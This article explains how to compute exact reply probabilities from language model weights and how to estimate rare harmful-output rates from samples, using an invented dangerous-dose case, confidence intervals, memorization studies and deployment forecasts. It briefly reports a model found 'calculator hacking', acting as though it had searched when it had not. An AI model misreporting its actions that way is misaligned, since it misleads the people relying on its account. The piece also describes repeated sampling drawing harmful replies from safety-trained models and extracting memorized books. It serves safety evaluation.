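# Computing exact output probabilities and estimating rare failures from model weights

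## How language models assign probabilities and what access an investigator may have

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one small piece at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next piece, and the software around it usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. One prompt can lead to a huge number of different replies, some common and some very rare. When a rare reply does harm, an investigator may want to know how probable it was and how often the model fails in the same way. The model's weights are the numbers learned in training that determine what the network computes. Someone who can run the model from its weights can calculate the reply's probability directly, and can often estimate the failure rate with far fewer runs than it would take to sample replies and count the failures.

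Small failure probabilities matter when models are used very often. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* that if a billion people ran AI agents continuously, even a one-in-a-billion failure could happen many times.

### From a prompt to a probability

Language models process and generate text as tokens. A token may be a word, part of a word, a punctuation mark or a space, and each model has a fixed vocabulary, typically of tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens. In *The Token Not Taken*, Hydari and Iqbal (2026) work through a single step for a toy customer-service model with a vocabulary of four tokens, so a reader can check the arithmetic on a calculator.

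The network first turns everything it has read so far into a list of numbers, h. Each token i in the vocabulary has its own learned list of numbers, wᵢ, and an offset, bᵢ. The network multiplies the two lists entry by entry, adds up the results and adds the offset, which gives the token's raw score, or logit:

zᵢ = wᵢ · h + bᵢ

In the toy model the scores come out at 2.5 for "lookup_order", 1.35 for "escalate_case", 1.0 for "ask_clarify" and −1.0 for "deny_request". These are not yet probabilities, since one is negative and they do not add up to 1. The softmax function fixes both problems by taking the exponential of each score and dividing by the total:

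pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

T is the temperature, which the operator sets. At T = 1 the four exponentials are 12.182, 3.857, 2.718 and 0.368, which sum to about 19.125, so the probabilities are 0.637, 0.202, 0.142 and 0.019. Researchers usually work with the natural logarithm of a probability, called the log-probability, which is −0.45 for "lookup_order" and −3.95 for "deny_request". Softmax never returns exactly zero, so every possible reply, however bad, has some probability unless a further rule sets it to zero.

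The further rules are the decoding settings, which turn scores into a choice of token. Greedy decoding always takes the top token, and most software uses it when the temperature is set to zero (the formula would divide by zero there). Otherwise the software draws at random, and a higher temperature gives improbable tokens a better chance. In the toy example, "deny_request" has a probability of about 0.0008 at T = 0.5 and 0.079 at T = 2, a hundredfold difference from the same scores. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens and rescales their probabilities to sum to 1. With k = 2, "lookup_order" rises to 0.76, "escalate_case" rises to 0.24, and "deny_request" becomes impossible. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. With p = 0.9, the toy model keeps three tokens and again drops "deny_request". A probability computed under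 the wrong settings can easily be off by orders of magnitude, because the error compounds with each token.

Once the software has picked a token, it appends it to the text and the whole calculation runs again. The probability of a complete reply y to a prompt x is the product of the steps:

p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(y_L | x, y₁, …, y_{L−1})

The number of possible replies grows exponentially with length. For a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, Hydari and Iqbal count about 9.5 × 10⁹³ possible continuations of 20 tokens, and the same calculation gives about 10²⁸² for 60 tokens. Almost any particular long reply, harmless or not, is therefore very improbable, so a tiny probability for one reply is not, on its own, evidence that anything unusual happened.

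### Why the same prompt gives different replies

Most of the variation between replies to the same text comes from the random draw. The draw uses a pseudo-random number generator, an algorithm whose output only looks random, so a rerun with the same generator state, model, text and numerical conditions gives the same reply. The numerical conditions are hard to keep constant in a commercial service.

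Even greedy decoding can produce different text from the same prompt on different runs. Computers round when they add, so the order of addition changes the last digits of a sum, and in fast hardware routines that order depends on how many requests are processed together. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) describes how, when two tokens are nearly tied for most probable, a different batch of requests can reverse their order, and the text diverges from that point. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) finds, across several models and types of processor, that token probabilities vary negligibly between runs when they are close to 0 or 1, but significantly when they are between roughly 0.2 and 0.8. Most long replies contain some tokens in that range, so a reported probability should come with the hardware and batch size used to compute it.

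A change of model is more serious. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) notes that providers may switch to a new version without announcing it or changing the model's name. An investigator who queries the same name a month later may be measuring a different model. The prompt can also change unnoticed. In the formula above, x is everything the model reads, including hidden instructions from the operator, earlier turns of the conversation, stored memories and any documents the system looked up, so retyping the user's question into a new chat does not reproduce the prompt.

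### Three questions that sound alike

This example and its numbers are invented. A user asks an assistant how much of a medicine to take, and the assistant replies with a dangerous dose. The reply is 60 tokens long, and the assistant generated no hidden reasoning before it. Under the decoding settings used, that exact reply had a probability of 10⁻¹², while all the dangerous-dose replies to that prompt had a combined probability of 2 × 10⁻⁶. The assistant answers 50 million similar prompts a month, and its average failure rate across them is also 2 × 10⁻⁶.

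The probability of this exact output was 10⁻¹², the product of 60 token probabilities whose geometric mean is about 0.63. The same dangerous advice with one word or comma changed is a different output with its own probability.

**How often does this prompt produce any output of this kind?** The failure event is the set of outputs that count as the failure. The judge, which may be a pharmacist, a written rule or another model, decides which outputs belong to that set. The failure rate for the prompt is the sum of p(y | x) over every y in the failure event. In the dose case it is 2 × 10⁻⁶, or one run in 500,000, and the exact wording the user saw accounts for one two-millionth of that rate.

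The overall failure rate is the average of the per-prompt failure rate over the prompts that users send. Multiplying it by the number of prompts gives the expected number of failures. For example, if the rate is 2 × 10⁻⁶ and users send 50,000,000 prompts a month, the expected number is 100 a month.

A company that called the incident a one-in-a-trillion event would be giving the correct probability for the exact wording, but it would badly mislead people about the danger. If each of those 50 million monthly prompts had the same 10⁻¹² chance of producing that exact text, the text would appear about once in 1,700 years, while dangerous doses would appear three times a day.

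Looking at a single reply can mislead in the same direction. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five safety-trained models 313 plainly harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark, without trick prompts to get round the training. They compared one greedy reply per request with 10,000 replies sampled at temperature 1, and counted the requests that drew at least one harmful reply.

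| Model | One greedy reply | After 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B look equally safe in the left-hand column but differ by ten points in the right-hand one. The right-hand figures depend on the accuracy of the judge, which was another model. A judge that wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 10,000 would produce at least one false hit on about 63% of the requests. The low figure for Olmo-3-7B suggests that this judge errs less often, at least on that model's replies, though some of the hits may still be false.

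Estimating the failure rate across all users' prompts from one prompt is harder than the arithmetic of the dose case suggests. Angell and colleagues found that innocent rewordings of a request could shift the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. The invented case stipulates that similar prompts average the same rate, but real investigators would have to measure this. They have reason to expect the incident prompt to fail more often than average, because prompts with high failure rates cause more incidents and so are over-represented among the prompts that reach them. Searching for other prompts that break the model would not give them the average rate either, because, as Yang and colleagues observe, finding an input that triggers a failure does not by itself establish how frequent the failure is.

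The expected number of failures also differs from the chance of seeing at least one. Angell and colleagues give the example of a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of harm, and a footnote in their paper conflates the two. The expected number is one failure a day, but the chance of at least one on a given day is about 63% if the queries are independent. With 100 expected failures a month, the difference no longer matters because at least one failure is almost certain.

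### What each level of access shows

How well an investigator can answer these questions depends on how much access the model's owner grants. In *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) sort access into black-box (send prompts and read outputs), grey-box (see some internals, such as log-probabilities) and white-box (see and change all internals). A slightly different division is more useful for questions of probability.

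| Access | What the investigator can do | In the dose case |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | Send prompts and read replies | See whether a given run produces a dangerous dose, with no probability attached |
| Text with some log-probabilities | Also see the log-probability of each token in the reply and of a few alternatives | See how close a safe reply came to containing a different number |
| Prefill | Write the opening of the model's reply and have the model continue it | Fix the first 30 tokens of the harmful reply and read what follows |
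| Weight access | Run the model on any text under any settings, and read or change its internal computation | Read the probability of all 60 tokens of the harmful reply, and inspect the network's state just before the dose |

Prefill and log-probabilities are separate features, and a service may offer either without the other.

Services often return fewer log-probabilities than an investigator needs. A service may return them only for text that the model has just generated, which doesn't help with a reply that the model gives once in a trillion runs. To score a past reply, the investigator must be able to submit its tokens and get back the probability of each, which is the access that *A Statistical Framework for Training Data Auditing of Large Language Models* (2026) assumes. Services also list only a few alternative tokens at each position. *Diff Mining* (2026) notes that hosts cut these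 lists off at different ranks, in some cases perhaps after the top five. If the dangerous number was the ninth most probable token at its position, a top-five list shows only that its probability was no higher than the fifth's.

Access to log-probabilities from the leading commercial models has been shrinking. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, developers must remove requests for log-probabilities, along with temperature and top-p, unless they set the model's reasoning effort to "none". GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol have no such setting. GPT-6.1 Terra does, but its default is "medium", so its log-probabilities describe a configuration that many users never encountered. According to Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, the company's interface for software written for OpenAI's models ignores requests for log-probabilities and always leaves the field empty. Dong (2025), in *Unlock Gemini's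 reasoning*, announced log-probabilities for Google's Gemini models in July 2025. J_Kvt later asked on Google's developer forum, in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, why Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.6 Flash returned none, and was told that the 3.X models no longer provide them.

Anthropic has also withdrawn prefill, which an older help page, *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control*, recommended for steering format and tone. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*, a prefilled request to Claude Fable 5.2 returns an error, and developers have to leave out temperature, top-k and top-p. Losing these sampling controls probably hinders an investigator less than losing log-probabilities does, because if the product that failed ran on the default settings, those are the settings to test.

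An investigator can have access to a model's weights without holding a copy of them. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model. For a proprietary model, Charnock and colleagues describe arrangements in which outsiders work through a special interface while the parameters stay on the developer's servers, or test the model on the developer's premises. They also describe the risk to the developer, since even log-probabilities can let an outsider work out details of a model's architecture, and activations and gradients reveal more.

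They treat information about the model as separate from access to it, and an investigator needs both. Their scheme counts the operator's hidden instructions as minimal disclosure and the sampling settings as the next level up. Someone who has the dose assistant's weights but not its hidden instructions or sampling settings can compute a probability precisely, but it will be for a different prompt, or under different settings, from the ones that produced the user's reply.

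## How far repeated sampling can go

The simplest way to estimate a failure rate is to run the target model many times, have the judge mark each reply, and divide the number of failures by the number of runs. Statisticians call this direct or naive Monte Carlo. An investigator only needs to be able to send the same prompt repeatedly under the right settings, so the method works without access to the weights. Rarer failures take more runs to estimate, which makes a more efficient method more useful.

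### The error of a count

Suppose that n independent runs each fail with the same probability p. The number of failures, K, then follows the binomial distribution:

P(K = k) = C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the n runs fail. The estimate K/n is correct on average, and its standard error (roughly, its typical distance from the truth) is √(p(1 − p)/n). Dividing by p gives the error as a fraction of the rate itself, and for a rare failure 1 − p is so close to 1 that it drops out:

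relative error ≈ 1/√(np)

The expected number of failures is np, and the precision of the estimate depends on how many failures are observed. A hundred failures give a relative error of about 10% and four give about 50%, however rare the failure is. Halving the error takes four times as many runs. The runs must also be independent. If the software reuses one random seed, 10,000 runs may produce the same reply 10,000 times.

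The error has to be relative because a fixed margin means little when rates differ by orders of magnitude. McGrath and Burke (2021), in *Binomial confidence intervals for rare events*, show that a margin of 0.0004 is needlessly tight for a rate of one in ten, but for a rate of one in a million it gives an interval from 0 to 0.000401, hundreds of times wider than the rate. They recommend a margin between 10% and 50% of the rate, and calculate the runs needed as

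n = z²(1 − p\*) / (ε² p\*)

where ε is the relative margin, z is 1.96 for 95% confidence, and p\* is a guess at the rate. For a rate of one in a million and a 10% margin, the answer is about 380 million runs. The investigator has to supply p\* before starting, which is awkward when p is the unknown.

### What to report after few failures or none

The textbook 95% confidence interval, the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, doesn't work when no failures are observed. The estimated failure rate and its estimated standard error are then both zero, so the interval contains only zero and the failure looks impossible.

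The Clopper-Pearson interval avoids this by working from the binomial distribution itself. After x failures in n runs, its upper limit is the failure rate at which x or fewer failures would occur only 2.5% of the time. Its lower limit is the rate at which x or more would occur only 2.5% of the time. Intervals built this way contain the true rate at least 95% of the time. Most statistical software can compute the limits as quantiles of the beta distribution:

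lower = Beta(0.025; x, n − x + 1), upper = Beta(0.975; x + 1, n − x)

McGrath and Burke find that, for a margin of 40%, Clopper-Pearson's guarantee requires about 40% more runs than the other common intervals need.

If the failure rate is p, the chance of n runs without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 and solving for p gives almost exactly 3/n. So after n runs without a failure, the rate is below 3/n with 95% confidence, which is known as the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, urged surgeons to remember this rule when colleagues reported complication rates of zero. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, allow 2.5% at each end of the confidence interval even when there are no failures, which gives about 3.7/n, so a report should state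 which convention it uses.

The lower limit stays at zero until the first failure appears. Nazeri and colleagues sampled one model on one prompt at two temperatures. They saw no harmful replies at temperature 0.7, so the lower limit stayed at zero. At 1.0 they saw four, and the limits jumped as those failures appeared.

### The dose case

In the invented dose case, the prompt produces a dangerous dose with probability 2 × 10⁻⁶. The table gives a typical result for each number of runs. The first row uses the rule of three, and the others use 95% Clopper-Pearson intervals.

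| Runs | Expected failures | Chance of at least one | Typical finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.02 | 2% | No failures, so the rate is below 3 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 1.5 million | 3 | 95% | Between 4 × 10⁻⁷ and 5.8 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 7.7 million | 15 | Over 99.9% | Between 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ and 3.2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 50 million | 100 | Over 99.9% | Between 1.6 × 10⁻⁶ and 2.4 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 192 million | 384 | Over 99.9% | Between 1.8 × 10⁻⁶ and 2.2 × 10⁻⁶ |

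After 10,000 runs without a dangerous dose, the upper limit on the failure rate is still 150 times the true rate. Across the assistant's 50 million monthly prompts, a failure rate at that limit would produce 15,000 dangerous doses a month, while the real number is 100.

If the true failure rate is 2 × 10⁻⁶, about one investigator in fifty would see a failure within 10,000 runs, and would get a less accurate estimate than those who saw none. The estimate would be 10⁻⁴, which is fifty times too high. The 95% confidence interval, which can miss the true rate up to 5% of the time, would run from 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ to 5.6 × 10⁻⁴ and just miss it.

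A relative standard error of 10% takes 50 million runs. Being 95% confident of landing within 10% of the true value takes 192 million, as shown in the last row. Judging the replies also takes time. A pharmacist who read one reply every ten seconds for 2,000 hours a year would need about 70 years to read 50 million.

The count must exclude the reply that prompted the investigation, because nobody would be counting if it had not happened. An investigator who runs the model until the first failure, then reports one divided by the number of runs, will overstate the rate on average. In the dose case the average overstatement is about thirteenfold, because a few investigators hit a failure early and report rates far above the true one. To remove this bias, an investigator can run the model until it reaches a preset number of failures, m, and report (m − 1)/(N − 1), where N is the total number of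 runs.

### Graded failures and repeated attempts

Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn (2024), in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models*, built bounds for language models from repeated samples. Much of their work concerns unlearning, in which developers try to remove particular information from a trained model. One model appeared to have unlearned the Harry Potter books when judged by its greedy answers, but sampling produced correct answers, and the upper limit on the leak probability was above 10% for 38% of the questions. Because a small sample produces a high upper limit by itself, a high limit does not prove a high leak rate.

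For yes-or-no failures, their bound is the upper Clopper-Pearson limit with the whole 5% at one end. They also give a bound for failures that come in degrees, such as the share of a secret that a reply reveals. If X is the score of a new reply, then with confidence 1 − α, for every threshold x at once:

P(X > x) ≤ (fraction of sampled replies scoring above x) + √(ln(1/α) / (2n))

The graded bound holds for any distribution of scores, but it is poorly suited to rare failures. With the 1,024 replies per question that Scholten and colleagues used in several experiments, its square-root term is 3.8% at 95% confidence, so the bound cannot fall below 3.8% even if every reply is harmless. The yes-or-no bound from the same harmless replies would be 0.3%. The graded bound needs about 17 million replies to match the yes-or-no bound from 10,000 harmless ones. Anyone investigating a rare failure should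 therefore choose a score threshold before sampling and count the replies that cross it.

*Leak@k* (2025) criticises this work for measuring average leakage per reply, when an attacker can keep asking. For a single prompt, the leak rate per reply, p, is enough to calculate the chance of at least one leak in k independent attempts, which is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. The objection is stronger when the rate is averaged over prompts. An average of 1% could mean that every prompt leaks 1% of the time, in which case 100 attempts at each will extract something from about 63% of them. It could also mean that one prompt in a hundred always leaks and the rest never do, in which case 100 attempts at each will extract something from only 1%. An investigator worried about persistent users therefore needs the rate for each prompt.

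### Counting across real traffic

Scholten and colleagues acknowledge that they analyse only fixed prompts. An investigator can estimate the overall failure rate by drawing a new prompt from users' traffic for each run and counting the failures. The binomial formulas then apply as before. They do not apply when the investigator samples many replies to each of a few prompts, because a thousand replies to each of ten prompts make 10,000 runs but only ten draws from the traffic.

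OpenAI now counts failures this way before it releases models. *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (OpenAI, June 2026) introduced the method, called Deployment Simulation, and *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues) gives the details. The team picks user messages at random from de-identified conversations with an earlier model, discards everything after each message, and has the unreleased model write the next reply. A grader model checks the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and the fraction it flags is the forecast. After release, the team runs the same graders on real traffic to check the forecast. The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four deployments, including the traffic used for checking.

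The median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5, so if the true rate was 10 per 100,000, the forecast would be 15 or 6.7. This is good accuracy for rates so low. But for GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues found that in only 11 of 20 categories was simulation more accurate than assuming no change from the previous model, and its average score was no better. Simulation was more accurate in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by at least half.

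The tail errors were much larger. The worst for GPT-5.4 was on "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a browser tool as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 per 100,000 replies and the real rate was 35.2, a factor of 21. Chance can't plausibly explain this, since a sample of 200,000 would contain about 70 cases at the real rate, give or take eight. Williams and colleagues trace most of their largest errors to differences between the simulation and the live product, and estimate that the largest error would have been about a factor of 2.5 if the simulation had been perfectly faithful. Confidence intervals don't cover this kind of error, and more runs would not have corrected it.

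Sample size limits how rare a failure repeated sampling can measure. OpenAI puts the lowest measurable rate at about one in 200,000 messages, or 5 × 10⁻⁶, and the dose failure is rarer than that. When a category has no hits, the team adds half a failure to the count and one run to the total so that the forecast is never zero. This forecast mostly reflects the sample size. In the dose case, 10,000 runs without a failure would give a forecast of 5 × 10⁻⁵, which is 25 times too high.

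The threshold is higher still for kinds of failure nobody has thought to look for. Williams and colleagues assumed that their audit would catch any new misbehaviour that appeared at least ten times in about 700,000 conversations. Allowing for up to ten new kinds and a 5% risk of missing any of them, they could rule out only those with rates above 2.86 × 10⁻⁵, about 14 times the dose rate.

This floor still applies to OpenAI, even though it has the weights, the traffic and a lot of computing power, because the method uses the weights only to generate replies for counting. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. Williams and colleagues suggest skewing the sample towards misbehaviour and correcting for the skew, but leave that to future work.

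### When counting is the better choice

Counting is hard to improve on when failures are common. At a failure rate of 1%, 10,000 runs yield about 100 failures and a relative error of 10%. At a rate of one in 10,000, the same precision takes a million runs, which is probably still practical for short replies. Angell and colleagues were able to tell similar-looking models apart with 10,000 samples per request.

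A judge that needs little computation makes it practical to check more replies and so measure rarer failures. In the dose case, a short program could extract the number of milligrams and compare it with the maximum safe dose. In several experiments, Nazeri and colleagues used an even simpler judge that marked a reply as harmful if it contained any word on a list. A fast judge can still be inaccurate, however. At the failure rate in the dose case, a judge that wrongly flagged one in 100,000 harmless replies would raise five false alarms for every real failure.

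Outsiders can also count failures if they can send a model prompts and read its replies. Williams and colleagues repeated their forecasts using 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024, instead of OpenAI's private traffic. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to a factor of 2.44, which is still accurate enough to tell a common failure from a rare one.

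Counting also produces evidence that a court or an injured user can follow without statistical training, such as "We sent this prompt 10,000 times and 112 replies gave a dangerous dose." If the company disputes the number, it can repeat the test with the same settings.

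## Computing the probability of one specific output

An investigator who has the model's weights and a record of the harmful reply can calculate the probability of that reply without sampling. The result covers only that exact wording. For a short reply, the calculation usually takes seconds, even if the reply is so rare that sampling would probably never produce it again.

### Scoring a recorded reply

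1. **Rebuild the full context.** Collect everything the model had read when it began to reply, down to the special markers that the software inserts between speakers.
2. **Tokenize the recorded reply.** Use the token numbers from the server's logs if they survive. Several token sequences can spell the same text, so tokenizing saved text afresh may give a different sequence from the one the model wrote. Include the marker that ends the reply. Without it, the result is the probability of any reply that begins with these words.
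3. **Run the context and the reply through the model once.** The software feeds in the recorded tokens whatever the model would have chosen itself, which is called teacher forcing. The network makes a prediction after every position using only the tokens up to that point, so one pass gives the scores for every token of the reply.
4. **Apply the decoding settings at each position.** Turn the scores into probabilities under the service's temperature, top-k and top-p, and read off the probability of the token that comes next in the record.
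5. **Add the log-probabilities.** The exponential of the sum is the probability of the reply.

The last step uses the product formula for a complete reply, which follows from the definition of conditional probability. The tokens don't have to be independent, because each factor already takes account of everything before it. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

ln p(y | x) = Σₜ ln p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

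In the invented dose case, the 60 tokens have an average log-probability of −0.46 nats (a nat is the unit of the natural logarithm). The sum is −27.6, so the reply's probability is e^−27.6, or about 10⁻¹². Working in logarithms also avoids a loss of precision on longer replies. Ordinary 32-bit arithmetic stores numbers at full precision only down to about 10⁻³⁸, and the probability of a reply with the same average would fall below that after about 190 tokens.

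A long reply has a low total probability even when each of its tokens is likely. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, give the example of a text in which every token has a probability of 90%. The whole text has a probability of about 0.5% if it is 50 tokens long, and about 0.003% if it is 100. It therefore makes little sense to compare the totals of replies of different lengths. The average log-probability per token is a better guide, and an investigator can find its normal range by scoring a few hundred harmless replies to the same prompt. If their averages are also around −0.46, the wording of the harmful reply was not unusual.

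If the model wrote hidden reasoning before its reply, one pass can give the probability of the reply given that reasoning, or the joint probability of the reasoning and the reply. It can't give the probability of the reply given only the prompt, because that requires summing over all the reasoning that could have led to the reply.

### Finding where the reply turned harmful

The sum doesn't show which tokens made the reply improbable, so it helps to plot each token's log-probability and rank. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg et al., 2024) shows such a profile for a 50-token passage from the training data of Pythia 12B, an open model. The correct token ranked first at every position except one, where it ranked second. Greedy decoding chose the top-ranked token there and never returned to the passage, although sampling would have reproduced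 the passage 16.2% of the time.

Suppose the dangerous number in the dose reply has a probability of 2 × 10⁻⁶, or −13.1 nats. The other 59 tokens then contribute −14.5 nats, or 5 × 10⁻⁷. Almost half of the total log-probability comes from one token, and the rest comes from how improbable this exact wording is among all the possible wordings. The prompt's failure rate is also 2 × 10⁻⁶, as expected if the model gave the dangerous number with about the same probability however it worded the rest of the reply.

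Real profiles can be harder to interpret. If the assistant had written at token 12 that the medicine was harmless in any amount, the low probability might appear there, and the dangerous number might then be very likely to follow. An unusual adjective can also be less probable than a dangerous number. The dips show where the reply contains tokens the model was unlikely to produce, but someone still has to read the text to decide which ones mattered. It helps to look at the most probable alternatives at each dip, and to replace a suspect sentence with a harmless one and rescore the rest to see whether the dangerous number becomes less probable.

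### Temperature, top-k and top-p

Temperature acts inside the softmax at every position, so dividing the final sum by the temperature gives the wrong answer. The table shows the probability of the dose reply at three temperatures. For simplicity, the calculation assumes that each of the 59 other tokens has one competitor and a probability of 0.782 at temperature 1, and that the dangerous number competes only with the safe one.

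| Temperature | Other 59 tokens | Dangerous number | Whole reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.2 × 10⁻² | 4 × 10⁻¹² | 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| 1 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻¹² |
| 2 | 1.4 × 10⁻¹¹ | 1.4 × 10⁻³ | 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ |

Raising the temperature from 1 to 2 makes the dangerous number 700 times more probable, but it makes this exact reply fifty times less probable because the ordinary words around the number become less likely. A company that quoted only the last column could make the more dangerous setting look safer.

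Top-k and top-p sampling can reduce a reply's probability to exactly zero, because the product is zero if even one token falls outside the permitted set at its position. In the simplified dose case, the safe number has almost all the probability at its position, so top-p sampling at 0.95 removes the dangerous number. Top-k sampling with k = 40 would keep it if it ranked in the top 40. Greedy decoding is the extreme case, in which one reply has a probability of 1 and all others have 0.

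A computed probability of zero is useful when the server's log shows that the model wrote the reply, because it means the investigator has the wrong settings, context or model version. The one exception is a near-tie at the cut-off, where a rounding difference moves a token from 40th place to 41st when sampling is limited to the top 40. Programs also differ in whether they apply the temperature before or after top-p, which changes which tokens are kept.

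### From one probability to a number of tries

The use of this calculation to measure risk comes from research on memorization, the tendency of language models to store passages of their training data. Researchers used to test for it by giving a model the start of a passage and checking whether its greedy continuation matched the rest. Hayes and colleagues replaced this yes-or-no test with the probability of the exact continuation. If a single try produces an output with probability p, the number of tries needed to see it at least once with probability q is

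n ≥ ln(1 − q) / ln(1 − p)

The Pythia passage with a probability of 16.2% needs 4 tries for an even chance of appearing at least once and 17 for a 95% chance. The exact dose reply needs about 700 billion tries for an even chance and about 3 trillion for a 95% chance.

To check the formula, Hayes and colleagues took 250 Wikipedia passages and had a smaller Pythia model generate 1,000 continuations of each. The observed frequencies matched the computed probabilities. Nobody could run this check on an output with a probability of 10⁻¹², but the calculation is the same for small probabilities. An investigator can still test the software this way on a short, fairly common reply.

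The old test, greedy decoding, extracted 1.3% of 10,000 passages from the Enron emails, a collection of corporate messages, when run on the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model. Top-k sampling with unlimited tries extracted 9.04%. The greedy test also ranked two models wrongly for anyone worried about repeated attempts, since Pythia 1B leaked more than GPT-Neo 1.3B under greedy decoding but less under sampling at every number of tries. Hayes and colleagues suggested that others could use the method to measure the risk of harmful outputs, as in the dose case.

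### Two hundred books

Cooper and colleagues applied the method to 200 books and 14 open-weight models. Every ten characters through each book, they started a new passage, gave the model its first 50 tokens and computed the probability of the next 50 under top-k sampling, with k = 40 and a temperature of 1. *The Great Gatsby* gave about 27,000 overlapping passages. They computed each probability in a single teacher-forced pass, rather than one token at a time as Hayes and colleagues had done. Such a pass takes less compute than generating even one continuation, but the experiments still took 394 GPU-days.

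They counted a passage as memorized if its probability was at least 0.1%, or one success in 1,000 tries. For a 50-token passage, that requires an average probability of about 87% per token. They set the threshold high because they would rather miss some memorized passages than count text that a model could predict well without having memorized it.

To test the threshold, they scored text that the models could not have memorized. One test used Phi 4, a model that Microsoft did not train on whole copyrighted books, and another used four books published after the Llama models' training data ended. The only passages above the threshold were copyright notices, famous quotations and similar text that appears all over the internet. In one of the new novels, no other passage out of about 62,000 reached a probability of even 10⁻¹⁵, a trillion times below the threshold. These results are strong evidence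 that the method rarely misclassifies good guessing as memorization. The dose reply's probability of 10⁻¹² would be high for a passage from an unfamiliar novel, but it isn't suspicious for an assistant's reply, because such replies are much more formulaic than fiction.

Most models had memorized little of most books, with Llama 3.1 70B the main exception. For that model, passages with a probability of at least 1% covered 91% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, and passages with a probability of at least 50% covered 43%. In *Sandman Slim*, a novel by one of the authors suing Meta, passages with a probability of at least 1% covered only 0.4% of the book. A random sample of passages from the whole collection of books would not have revealed this, since only about 0.6% of passages sampled that way passed the 0.1% threshold for the same model.

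Cooper and colleagues then recovered almost the entire Harry Potter book from the opening "Mr. and Mrs. D". They used beam search, which keeps several promising continuations at each step and returns the most probable one it finds, and they supplied the chapter headings where the model would otherwise have stopped. The result scored 0.992 for similarity to the original, where 1 is a perfect match. They note that beam search sometimes produces in one attempt a passage that ordinary sampling would produce once in 1,000 attempts. An output that is improbable under one set of decoding settings may therefore be easy to obtain under another.

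### When the reconstruction differs from the service

Everything so far assumes that the investigator's set-up matches that of the service that produced the reply. The most damaging mismatches are usually in the input. In Cooper and colleagues' work, giving Llama 3.1 70B 800 tokens of context from Toni Morrison's *Beloved* instead of 50 raised the share of the book that passed the threshold from about 12.5% to nearly 80%, even though the words to be predicted were the same. A missing system prompt (the operator's hidden instructions) can raise or lower a score just as drastically, and no standard correction exists. An investigator who can't obtain the prompt can score the reply under several plausible versions and report the range, though the score under the real prompt may lie outside it.

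The software that runs the model can also alter the input without warning. *The Silent Hyperparameter* (Pape, Evertz and Schönherr, 2026) compared five such programs, called inference engines, with a reference implementation. One of them, Ollama, added a start-of-text marker even when set to leave the prompt unchanged. Removing the marker raised Llama 3.1 8B's score on a set of school maths problems by 8.3 percentage points. Ollama also applied a default penalty on repeated tokens, and switching that off raised another model's score by 11.7 points. These figures measure accuracy, but the penalty also changes token probabilities directly, so a scoring program has to apply it too.

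The same kind of mistake can also have little effect. Cooper and colleagues found that Hayes and colleagues had left out the start marker for the Pythia models. Restoring it raised the share of Enron passages that Pythia 1B could produce at all from 5.27% to 5.52%. Because the size of the effect is so hard to guess, it is better to check the exact token sequence that reached the model than to reason about which markers matter.

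Quantization is another common source of mismatch. Providers often store a model's weights in fewer bits to save memory, and the compressed model assigns slightly different probabilities from the original. If the service ran a quantized version, the investigator needs that version. Even two formats with the same number of bits can produce different probabilities. When Cooper and colleagues switched Llama 3.1 from one 16-bit format to another, the results changed slightly, though not enough to affect their conclusions.

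### How far the numbers drift

Two computations with identical weights, tokens and settings can still give different results, because rounding depends on the other requests in the batch. *LLM-42* (2026) describes how these small errors carry over from layer to layer and token to token.

Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured a disagreement very similar to the one an investigator faces in *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*. In reinforcement learning, one engine generates the text and another scores it. They compared two engines on two models, using about 12 million tokens for each model. The dense model uses all its weights for every token, while the mixture-of-experts model sends each token through a few of its many sub-networks, or experts. The table gives the size of the difference in log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)).

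| Difference between engines | Dense | Mixture of experts |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation | 0.10 | 0.29 |
| Exceeded by 1 token in 100 | 0.34 | 1.06 |
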